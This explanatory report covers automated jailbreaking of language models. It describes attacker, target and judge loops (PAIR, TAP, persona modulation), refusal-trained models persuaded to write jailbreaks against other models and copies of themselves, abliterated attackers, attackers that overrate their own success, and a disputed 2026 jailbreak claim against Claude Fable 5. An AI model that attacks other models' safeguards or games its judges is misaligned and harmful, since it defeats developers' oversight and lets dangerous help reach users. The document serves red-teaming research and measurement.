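# Using a jailbroken AI model to attack another model's safety filters

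## Refusals, safety classifiers and the three roles in an automated jailbreak

Companies that offer large language models to the public, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-4, train them to refuse certain requests, including those for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Some companies also add filters around the model. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained or configured it to withhold. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand. Researchers have since automated much of the work with other language models, which can write an attempt, read the refusal and try again without human input. The practice made the news in June 2026, when a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken the newly released Claude Fable 5 with the help of several AI agents.

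### Learned refusals and separate classifiers

Safety fine-tuning is training after the main training run that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. After the main run, a model can continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers then train it on examples of good replies, or have people rate its replies and train it to produce more like the highly rated ones. The second method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Safety fine-tuning makes models harder to misuse. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic compared four types of model at three sizes. The type trained with human feedback became harder to provoke into harmful output as its size increased, while the other three showed no such trend.

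A refusal learned this way comes from the same network that produces the model's other responses, with no separate component checking the request first. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal depends on one direction in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Models largely stopped refusing a standard set of 100 harmful instructions when the researchers removed that direction, and refused harmless instructions when they added it.

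*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 11 categories of refusal have different directions, although pushing a model along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), separated the model's internal signal that a request is harmful from its signal to refuse. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal signal without removing the harmfulness signal, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request internally as harmful and answer it anyway.

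A safety classifier is a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks or reroutes those it classifies as dangerous. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained two classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and is not allowed. One read the user's prompt, and the other read the answer as it was generated. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt, because some answers look harmless on their own. To save computing, they also put a classifier that needs less computation in front of one that needs more. In one version, the first classifier read all the traffic and passed about a tenth of it to the second.

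Their final system uses a linear probe for its low-compute stage. The probe is a small formula that reads the main model's own activations, so it is less separate from that model than the word "classifier" suggests. The finding by Zhao and colleagues offers one possible reason why a probe could still work on a jailbroken model, which is that the signal of harm may remain in the activations after the model stops refusing. This explanation is a guess.

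Fable 5 has both kinds of safeguard. Anthropic describes its classifiers as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and stop the main model from responding. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, about biology and chemistry, or about copying the model's abilities into a competitor, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Persuading Fable 5 not to refuse therefore leaves the classifiers running, as Anthropic told SecurityWeek in June 2026. But classifiers cover only the subjects their developer chose, and on other subjects the system relies mostly on the model's learned refusals. Anthropic also acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that users can sometimes trick the classifiers into letting harmful output through. Anyone who reports a jailbreak of such a system needs to establish which safeguard failed and which model wrote the answer.

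### Access and turns

Most of these attacks need only black-box access, which means sending text to a model and reading its replies, as an ordinary user does. Kritz, Robinson and colleagues chose this condition for *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025) because it best matches how the public uses these models. Their attackers could converse with the target but could not write the start of its reply. White-box access also includes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Outsiders can have it only for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and whose developers cannot recall or monitor the copies.

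A single-turn attack tries to jailbreak the target with one message. A multi-turn attack uses several messages in the same conversation, with the target's earlier replies still in its context. The distinction is easy to miss in automated attacks, because an attacker may send dozens of messages, each in a new conversation. Each attempt is still a single-turn attack, since only the attacker has a record of the earlier failures.

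Anthropic calls a jailbreak narrow if it unblocks a specific behaviour and universal if it unblocks a wide range of behaviours. A loop that finds a new prompt for each request can succeed often without finding a universal jailbreak.

### Attacker, target and judge

Suppose a company gives a chatbot, the target, the password "heron" and tells it to keep the password secret. A second model, the attacker, receives the goal of obtaining the password and writes the target a message. The target refuses but mentions that the password is the name of an animal. The judge, which decides whether the attack has worked, compares the reply with the password and returns a 0 for failure. The attacker now has its message, the reply and the score, and can use the detail about the animal in its next message. This repeats until the judge returns a 1 or the attacker runs out of attempts.

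This attack is adaptive because the next prompt changes in response to the target's answer. Sending a fixed list of a thousand prompts is also automated, but those prompts stay the same whatever the target answers.

It is easy to judge whether a chatbot has revealed a password, but much harder to judge whether a page of chemistry counts as real help. A target can also answer willingly with something false or useless. If the chatbot had offered the wrong password, such as "magpie", a judge that looked only for a willing tone would have recorded a success. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, tested six candidate judges against the majority view of three experts on 100 prompts and responses. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, 88% of the time, but called 16% of the harmless cases jailbreaks. Llama Guard, an openly available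 classifier, made that mistake in only 7% of them but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. The researchers chose Llama Guard because they preferred to undercount jailbreaks, so their published success rates are probably too low.

An attacker that grades itself makes the opposite error and counts failures as successes. Kritz and colleagues found many such false successes when they tried this, so they used GPT-4o as an outside judge. They then had another model, o3, re-examine the attempts GPT-4o had judged successful. They never showed the attacker o3's verdicts, because an attacker that sees its grader's verdicts may learn to get passing ones without jailbreaking the target. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, likewise used a quick scorer to steer the attack and a panel of five models to decide whether it had succeeded, with four votes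 required. The panel upheld between 15.5% and 93.8% of the successes the quick scorer had flagged, depending on the target and the method. That range is so wide that a success rate based only on the quick scorer is hard to interpret.

Researchers were using models to test other models before the public chatbots. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had one model write half a million questions, put them to a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies, which made up 3.7% of the total. They also trained the question-writing model on its successes, but it did not try to overcome refusals as later attackers do. Chao and colleagues added that step in 2023 with Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), in which an attacker model repeatedly rewrites a single prompt based on the target's last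 answer and that answer's score. Later that year, *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which the attacker writes several variants at each step and an evaluator model discards the weak ones before they reach the target. Both methods are still in use, and Franco ran them against Claude models in 2026.

### Where a willing attacker comes from

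The loop requires a model that will write attacks, but a well-trained commercial model will usually refuse. The three ways around this have very different implications for the developer of the attacking model.

A jailbroken attacker is a refusal-trained model that has been prompted into helping jailbreak other models. Kritz and colleagues had an experienced human tester prompt models into this role over several turns, then used them to attack the target models. The attackers sometimes reverted to refusing partway through. This approach appeals to an adversary because a model may refuse requests for jailbreaks less reliably than requests for the harmful information itself. The attacker runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can in principle notice the traffic, close the adversary's account or retrain the model.

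An abliterated model is an open-weight model whose refusals someone has removed by altering its weights, a technique based on the finding by Arditi and colleagues. It doesn't have to be jailbroken before it will attack another model. Franco ran abliterated versions of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family, on local machines so that an attacker's refusals would not distort the measurements. No outside party can monitor or switch off an attacker that runs locally. However, such an attacker can be only as capable as the best model available for download, and Kritz and colleagues used refusal-trained models partly because they considered the open-weight attackers in earlier studies less capable.

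Other models comply when told to attack. PAIR's main attacker was an ordinary open-weight model, Mixtral, working from written instructions. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) extended the approach to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. According to the updated text of the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), four such models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, conducted whole multi-turn attacks autonomously. With attackers like these, the operator has no refusal to overcome, because whatever training the developer gave them against harmful requests did not stop them from treating an attack on another model as an ordinary task.

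The basic loop already uses three models, but "multi-agent" usually means that several models share the attacker's work: one plans, others write prompts in parallel, and another screens the drafts. This widens the search and saves queries. When Mehrotra and colleagues cut TAP down to a single variant per step, its success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. When they kept the variants and dropped the screening, success stayed within 12 points of the full method, but the attack needed nearly twice as many queries. The gain came from how the search was organised, and a single model called repeatedly can fill several of the roles, so the label "multi-agent" alone is not a good guide to an attack's strength.

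### Counting successes

Attack success rate (ASR) is either the share of attempts or the share of harmful requests that end in a jailbreak. These two rates can differ several-fold on the same data. Suppose the chatbot now guards four passwords, and two attackers, A and B, each get five tries at each password.

| Password | A's successes in 5 tries | B's successes in 5 tries | Obtained by either? |
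|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | No |

Per attempt, the rate is 6 out of 40, or 15%. Per request, attackers A and B each obtained two of the four passwords, so the rate is 50% for each. If a password counts as lost once any attacker has it, the rate is 75%. All of these rates are correct, but they have different uses. The 15% estimates how many attack messages get through, while the 75% is closer to the success rate of an adversary who can run every available attacker and needs only one success.

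Repeated tries alone can greatly raise the success rate per request. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1% and K = 392, that chance is 98%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) takes the figure of 392 from a published comparison in which one method scored 89% on the best of 392 responses and its rival scored 31% on a single response. The published conclusion was that the first method was more effective, but the scores don't support it because the methods had different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also put 160 plain requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each with no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same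 model, though with a different judge.

Franco divides confirmed jailbreaks by attempts, counting each complete run of a method on one request as one attempt. TAP's 7,826 attempts against Opus 4.8 are therefore 7,826 requests, each tried with a tree of prompts, so the TAP figure is in practice a per-request rate. Chao and colleagues also count per request, and allow PAIR up to 90 queries for each.

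The requests themselves can inflate a rate. Of ten supposedly forbidden political requests in one widely used set, Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. So can the judge. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured ASR = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)).

A judge that is equally accurate on two targets can still make one look safer than the other. Suppose half the attacks on each target succeed, and the judge labels 80% of the answers from each correctly. If it catches 90% of real jailbreaks on the first target and wrongly flags 30% of harmless answers, the measured success rate is 60%. If it catches 76% on the second and wrongly flags 16%, the measured rate is 46%. The judge's errors account for the entire 14-point difference.

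## The June 2026 claim that a jailbroken Opus 4.8 helped break Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks the cybersecurity safeguards. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release without them.

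Anthropic rerouted flagged requests to Opus 4.8 instead of blocking them because it thought an answer from a weaker model would serve users better than a refusal. It set the classifiers cautiously, knowing they would catch some harmless requests, and for the time being sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. In its early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved rerouting.

This design makes it harder to tell which model wrote an answer. One conversation can contain text from both, and Opus 4.8 is easier to jailbreak. 0DIN, an AI security company, counted 91 working jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. A cropped screenshot can leave out the notice that Opus 4.8 has taken over. Anthropic also hid some limits on Fable 5 at launch. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company backed down after AI researchers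 and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

Anthropic expected attacks on the system and had evidence that some might succeed. Participants in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. An outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful single-turn requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none of the requests. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short testing window. CNAS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that the institute had a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to multi-turn agentic work within days.

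Anthropic also ran its own automated attacker, which had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task and could restart or rewind the conversation whenever a safeguard blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than earlier public Claude models, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks.

### Pliny's post

On 10 June, Pliny the Liberator announced on X that Fable 5's restrictions had been broken. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny described using sophisticated multi-agent prompting and claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny offered several screenshots as evidence and also posted what was allegedly Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts.

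One of the agents was reportedly a jailbroken Opus 4.8. If so, Pliny used it to attack a more capable model from the same company. This claim is the least well supported part of the story. SecurityWeek mentions Opus 4.8 only as the model that answers rerouted requests, and reports no comment from Anthropic on whether Opus 4.8 helped with the attack.

Even if the system prompt is genuine, it is not evidence that Fable 5 gave anyone harmful help. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not treat techniques for extracting them as a cybersecurity risk.

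### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. It said Pliny's method coaxes the model to continue after it has refused, exploiting a long-standing weakness of nearly all large language models. The method does not switch off the classifiers, which Anthropic considers its strongest protection.

That is a fair description of the design, but the classifiers Anthropic listed at launch don't cover psychological manipulation, one of the subjects in Pliny's post. If Fable 5 gave help with manipulation that it was trained to refuse, the relevant safeguard, the model's own refusal, failed.

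Anthropic also examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not written some of them. SecurityWeek does not report which model had. One possible explanation is that requests were rerouted to Opus 4.8. Another is that an observer mistook an attacker's draft for the target's answer, since the attacking agents in a multi-agent system also write text on dangerous subjects. If Opus 4.8 was one of those agents, it could be the source under either explanation. A harmful answer from Opus 4.8 would be evidence that Opus 4.8 had been jailbroken, but would not establish whether Fable 5 had been.

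Anthropic conceded in its reply that Fable 5 wrote some of the disputed answers, but said these contained only general information from public sources and offered no meaningful help towards real harm. An expert could check this for the screenshots Pliny published, but not for anything Pliny held back.

Finally, Anthropic reviewed recent usage more widely and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to generate dangerous content. The strength of this finding depends on how well the company can recognise a bypass after the fact, since a later search may also miss answers that the classifiers missed. Anthropic had data for the review because it requires all Fable 5 traffic to be retained for 30 days, partly to study new jailbreaks. It then deletes the data in almost all cases, so most of the records from that week are probably gone.

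Outsiders can therefore be confident only that Pliny made the claim, that Anthropic disputed it, and that both describe a method that got Fable 5 to continue past at least some refusals. For what the answers contained and which model wrote each one, outsiders have to rely on Pliny's screenshots and Anthropic's reading of them. The screenshots also omit the failed attempts. Outsiders cannot check the usage review, and they cannot measure what Opus 4.8 contributed without the full record of messages between the agents.

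### What counts as a jailbreak

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a "true" jailbreak bypasses its core safeguards and provides meaningful help with high-risk activities, such as developing bioweapons or sophisticated cyberattacks. Pliny's claim requires only the ordinary, wider meaning. By that definition, getting Fable 5 to write an answer it would otherwise have refused to give is a jailbreak, even if the same information is in a library.

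Other commentators also used the wider meaning. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, describes the restriction on creating cyberattacks as "bypassed within days", without distinguishing the model's refusals from the classifiers.

Anthropic later used a looser definition. *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June, describes jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and counts training the model to decline dangerous requests as one of those safeguards. It also introduces a category of minor jailbreaks, which get past the classifiers only for requests that are very unlikely to be harmful, and places all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by then in that category. Under this definition, Pliny may well have found a jailbreak, and the remaining dispute is about how serious it was.

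The strict definition suits a company deciding whether it has an emergency. It is less useful for judging automated attackers, because an attacker that defeated every refusal but no classifier would score zero, even though it could do real damage to a model that has no classifiers.

### The bypass behind the export controls

Two days after Pliny's post, the US government restricted Fable 5 over a different bypass. Anthropic received the order at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, was using a script to send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the replies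 stopped at 9:59pm. According to CNAS, the government had never used the powers behind the order to restrict an AI model.

0DIN names Pliny's post as the immediate cause of the order, but the other accounts point to researchers at Amazon. On 13 June, the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) relayed the Wall Street Journal's reporting on their role. Anthropic later confirmed that the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers. CNAS mentions Amazon and several other companies.

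Anthropic showed the report privately to Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers took code with known or deliberately planted flaws and asked several models to review its security. Fable 5 refused, but it complied with an ordinary request to repair the code. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that tested the repairs. In this account, no second model persuaded Fable 5 to comply, so the episode provides no evidence about jailbroken models as attackers.

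The administration, Anthropic and Moussouris differed on what counts as a jailbreak. CNAS reports that the administration spoke of a jailbreak disclosed by a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic called it a potential, narrow and non-universal jailbreak, and complained that the government had provided only verbal evidence. Moussouris said it was not a bypass at all, because defenders need a model to find, repair and test flaws, and argued that nobody could remove that ability without making the model worse at defence.

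Anthropic's strongest evidence that the bypass was minor was a comparison with other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models that Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic's statement of 12 June had mentioned only the discovery of known, minor vulnerabilities. The exploit matters because Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block. Its argument that the bypass was minor therefore depends on other models having the same ability.

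### The return of Fable 5 and a scale for severity

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong.

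The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it does not show how well the classifier would resist an adaptive attack. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, much as Moussouris had warned. She later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders while their adversaries carry on.

Fable 5 stayed on the market. On 18 July, Willison (2026) noted in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that Anthropic would include the model in its Max and Team Premium subscriptions from 20 July.

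With the redeployment came a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on 3 July. Anthropic was developing it with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. As Anthropic sets it out, an assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

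- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of distinct offensive tasks on which the technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. But if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw whose existence in widely used software became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had led a model to discover the flaw before anyone else did. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

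The scale would cover only the cybersecurity part of the claim in Pliny's post, since it has no rating for answers about manipulation or explosives. If Anthropic is right that Fable 5's answers offered no meaningful help beyond public sources, that part would rate CJS-0 regardless of the other criteria.

Automation most directly affects ease of weaponization. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, a jailbreak scores low on this criterion if it takes skilled prompting and many retries. An attacker model can supply both, so a technique that scores low when a person carries it out could score higher once someone packages it with such a model. The published criteria allow for this, since they give higher scores where the model does more and the user needs less expertise.

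CNAS had proposed its own four-part test on 26 June. Like Anthropic's, it covers breadth and danger, but it adds depth, meaning whether the jailbreak lasts through a single exchange, a longer conversation or extended agentic work. Measuring depth would help in a case like Pliny's, where a screenshot of one answer gives little evidence of whether the model would keep complying through a long task.

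### Later cases, and what one case can establish

Reports from later in 2026 document parts of the arrangement that Pliny claimed. In July, *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) described a model that OpenAI uses to attack its own models. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6 against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads, and considered it too effective to release. Unlike the Opus 4.8 in Pliny's claim, GPT-Red did not have to be jailbroken, because OpenAI built it for attack.

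Attackers have also used jailbroken models for sustained hacking against other kinds of target. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that a Russian-speaking actor called Trim had built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. In November, *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) covered an attack by a jailbroken agent running on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. These cases make it more believable that a jailbroken Opus 4.8 could have kept cooperating long enough to be useful, but they are weak evidence that it would be good at getting another model to stop refusing.

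A single verified case can show that an attack is possible, but it isn't enough to estimate a success rate, because nobody knows how many attempts failed or how many people tried and didn't report it. It is also poor evidence of what any one component contributed, especially when an expert ran the attack.

The same screenshot would have been more informative about Opus 4.8 if it had come from a beginner. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Pliny would break a new model 90% of the time alone and 95% of the time with a useful helper. One success is then almost equally likely whether or not the helper was useful. If a beginner would succeed 5% of the time alone and 50% of the time with a useful helper, one success would be ten times as likely with a useful helper as without one.

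To measure how much a jailbroken Opus 4.8 helped, a researcher would have to run the attack on the same requests with and without it, allow the same number of tries each time, and record the failures and which model wrote each answer.

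## Experiments that turned refusing models into attackers

Well before June 2026, researchers had used older models to test the arrangement Pliny described. They persuaded a chatbot that normally refuses to write jailbreaks to write them anyway, had it attack another chatbot or a copy of itself, and recorded both failures and successes.

### GPT-4 as a writer of jailbreaks

In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (2023), Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues wrote one jailbreak by hand, which got GPT-4 to act as a research assistant. GPT-4 then wrote all the other jailbreaks in the main experiment. The technique, persona modulation, steers a model into playing a character who would comply with requests the model normally refuses. The researchers estimated that a successful attack of this kind took a person between one and four hours.

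The researchers listed 43 categories of content that providers prohibit, and GPT-4 supplied one request for each. For every request, it devised five characters and wrote three prompts per character. Each target model answered every prompt three times, giving 45 answers per category and 1,935 in total per model. As a control, the researchers put each request to each model 20 times without a jailbreak.

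| Target | Harmful answers without the attack | Harmful answers with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.4% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4 | 0.2% | 42.5% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.2% | 35.9% |

GPT-4 wrote the prompts without seeing any target's replies, so the attack was not adaptive. The same prompts still worked on Anthropic's Claude 2 and on Vicuna, an open-weight model. The attack succeeded most often on Claude 2, although the researchers had developed it on GPT-4.

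These rates are shares of answers, so the share of requests that succeeded at least once would be higher. The judge, again GPT-4, also missed about a third of the harmful answers in a sample of 300 that the researchers labelled by hand. But some requests were mild, such as a question about the roles of men and women in society, and an answer could count as harmful for its opinions. The attack worked best on xenophobia (96%), disinformation campaigns (83%) and sexism (81%). The averages are therefore weak evidence about technical help with a weapon or a drug. The researchers obtained that kind of help in separate trials, where a person adjusted GPT-4's drafts.

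Automating the attack mainly saved labour. Producing 45 answers in one category cost less than $3 and took under ten minutes. The fully automated attack could be less successful than a hand-built one, but a person who corrected GPT-4's work along the way could match the hand-built attack in 10 to 30 minutes.

All three targets are long out of date, so the rates are now of historical interest. The more durable finding is that one jailbreak was enough to make a refusing model write many more.

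### A detour around refusal

Kritz and colleagues studied that step in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*. Their central idea is that a model's safeguards may be weaker against requests to attack other models than against requests for harmful content. An adversary who cannot get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent can instead focus on getting it to attack other models, then leave the rest to it. If the target is a copy of the same model, the adversary gets past its safeguards without devising a direct jailbreak.

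A plausible reason for such a gap is that messages meant to test another model's refusals need not contain dangerous information, and security researchers have legitimate reasons to ask for them. Training a model to refuse all such requests would make it less useful for safety work.

According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), most earlier studies used attackers with minimal safety training because safety-trained models usually refuse to take part. These studies therefore left the attacking abilities of the strongest commercial models largely unmeasured.

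In a study by Kritz and colleagues, an experienced human tester persuaded the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help with jailbreaking, without disguising the task. The tester then added some general guidance on jailbreaking. The researchers placed the unedited conversation at the start of other models' contexts. Ten of twelve other model versions took on the role and wrote jailbreak attempts against GPT-4o. The human work had to be done only once, after which an attacker could pursue any request against any target without further help.

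This transfer is the best evidence for the central idea, since a conversation written for one Anthropic model also recruited models from OpenAI and Google. The test was easy to pass, though, because a model only had to agree and produce some attempts, whether or not they worked. The result also doesn't show how much weaker the refusal to attack another model is than the refusal to produce harmful content. Measuring that would require putting the same effort into a direct jailbreak of the same models.

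Scale AI, the company behind the research, published the method but kept the persuading prompts private because they convert models so easily. It also argued that any dedicated team would eventually discover such techniques. Keeping the prompts private makes casual misuse harder, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the exact test on newer models.

### Planning, attack and debrief

Once a model has agreed to attack, a fixed workflow takes it through repeated cycles of three phases.

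In the planning phase, the attacker receives one harmful request and either a strategy to try or permission to choose its own. It then writes a plan that the target never sees. In the attack phase, the workflow sends everything the attacker writes to the target and returns the target's replies as user messages, for a set number of turns. In the debrief, GPT-4o reads the conversation and gives a verdict with a reason. The attacker then reviews the attempt and writes a plan for improving the attack.

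If the attack failed, the next cycle begins with the earlier plans, conversations and verdicts still in the attacker's context. The attacker's weights don't change, so it can learn about the target only from this context. It can adjust its approach based on which attempts the target refused immediately and which got a partial answer. After at most ten cycles with one strategy, the workflow deletes the failed attempts, keeps the conversation that persuaded the model to act as an attacker, and moves on to the next strategy.

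No attacker produced a useful attack in its first cycle, before it had seen the target respond. Attackers succeeded in later cycles, and reasoning models succeeded faster. Kritz and colleagues conclude that sampling many opening attempts from an attacker that has no earlier failures to draw on would be a mistake.

The timing matters because the attackers had many tries. In the main experiment, each could use ten cycles with its own ideas and ten with each of eight strategies written by human testers, for a total of 90 cycles per request. If every cycle had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker that learned nothing would still succeed on about 97% of requests. A high final success rate is therefore poor evidence of learning. The failure of the first cycle is better evidence, because independent retries would succeed as often in the first cycle as in any later one. A more direct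 test would be to give an attacker the same number of cycles but erase its memory after each one.

### Results against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The main experiment used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection for comparing attacks. The researchers chose GPT-4o as the easier target and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the harder one. The attack on a request counted as successful if any of the attacker's cycles worked.

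Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, succeeded on 97.5% of the requests against GPT-4o, about as often as expert human testers. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best jailbroken attacker was OpenAI's o3, which succeeded on 60.5%. The jailbroken attackers matched or beat the other automated methods on GPT-4o, but the best of those methods did better on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers took most of the competing scores from other publications and included them only to check that their own attackers were capable. They caution against treating the scores as a ranking.

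An earlier version of the study tested older attackers. Scale AI's summary of it lists success rates against GPT-4o of 93% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 91% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These rates were already so close to the maximum that GPT-4o was too easy a target to separate good attackers from better ones. The results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the target show more clearly what the newer attackers added.

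The experiments also show how much the attackers relied on human help. Each attacker first tried its own ideas and received human-devised strategies only if those failed. The strategies helped every attacker, more so against Claude 3.5 Sonnet than against GPT-4o. With them, even models without extended reasoning became strong attackers, because they were good at carrying out a plan they were given. Human testers had also written the conversation used to persuade the models to attack, and had at first guided the debriefs, before the researchers turned the best guidance into fixed prompts. The 60.5% success rate therefore reflects a good deal of human expertise as well as the model's own ability.

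However, Kritz and colleagues found that the attacking models sometimes wrote attacks unlike anything human testers or earlier algorithms would produce, and that they were exceptionally good at imitating professionals. A jailbroken attacker is therefore a useful addition to a human team testing its company's safeguards, even where it succeeds less often than the humans do.

The attackers overrated their own success, so the study relied on outside judges. But the final judge, o3, was also one of the attackers. As judge it had a different prompt, but it still judged answers that another copy of o3 had elicited. A panel of judges unrelated to the attackers would have removed the doubt about o3's impartiality.

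### Models that attack copies of themselves

In a self-attack, the attacker and target are the same model, but only the attacker's context includes the conversation that persuaded the model to attack. If the attack succeeds, an adversary needs access to only one model.

Kritz and colleagues measured self-attack success on 50 HarmBench requests, mostly about weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and illegal activity. Each attacker had ten cycles per request and no human strategies. Across twelve months of model release dates, success rose by 28% for Claude models and by 66% for both Gemini and OpenAI models, though it is unclear from the wording whether these are percentage points or relative increases. Recent Gemini models had especially high rates, and o3 and GPT-4.1 were far more vulnerable to self-attack than GPT-4o.

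The figures aren't enough to conclude that safeguards got worse during that year. As the researchers point out, a low self-attack rate can mean a strong safeguard or a weak attacker. A rising rate is also ambiguous, because a new model changes both the attacker and the safeguard.

To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose an old model breaks its own safeguards on 20% of requests and its successor's on 10%. The successor breaks the old model's safeguards on 80% of requests and its own on 50%. The success rate of self-attacks rises from 20% to 50%, even though the successor's safeguards are stronger against both attackers.

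The main experiment held the targets fixed, which helps separate the effect of better attackers from that of weaker safeguards. The reasoning models, most of them newer, were the stronger attackers against both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so at least part of the rise in self-attack success probably reflects better attackers. The cause matters to developers, though not to adversaries. A developer can respond to weakened safeguards by training the model to refuse more reliably, but improved attackers are a problem that may return with every more capable model.

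### Refusals, misreadings and second thoughts

Two of the twelve models did not become attackers. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an extremely high refusal rate. When the workflow got it to say it was willing, it often went back to refusing one or more turns later. Kritz and colleagues conclude that it had a strong safeguard against this kind of work.

The human tester had originally persuaded the October 2024 version of the same name, so whatever protected the June version did not reliably protect its successor. The comparison is uneven because the tester had worked directly on the October version, and a conversation tailored to the June version might have succeeded.

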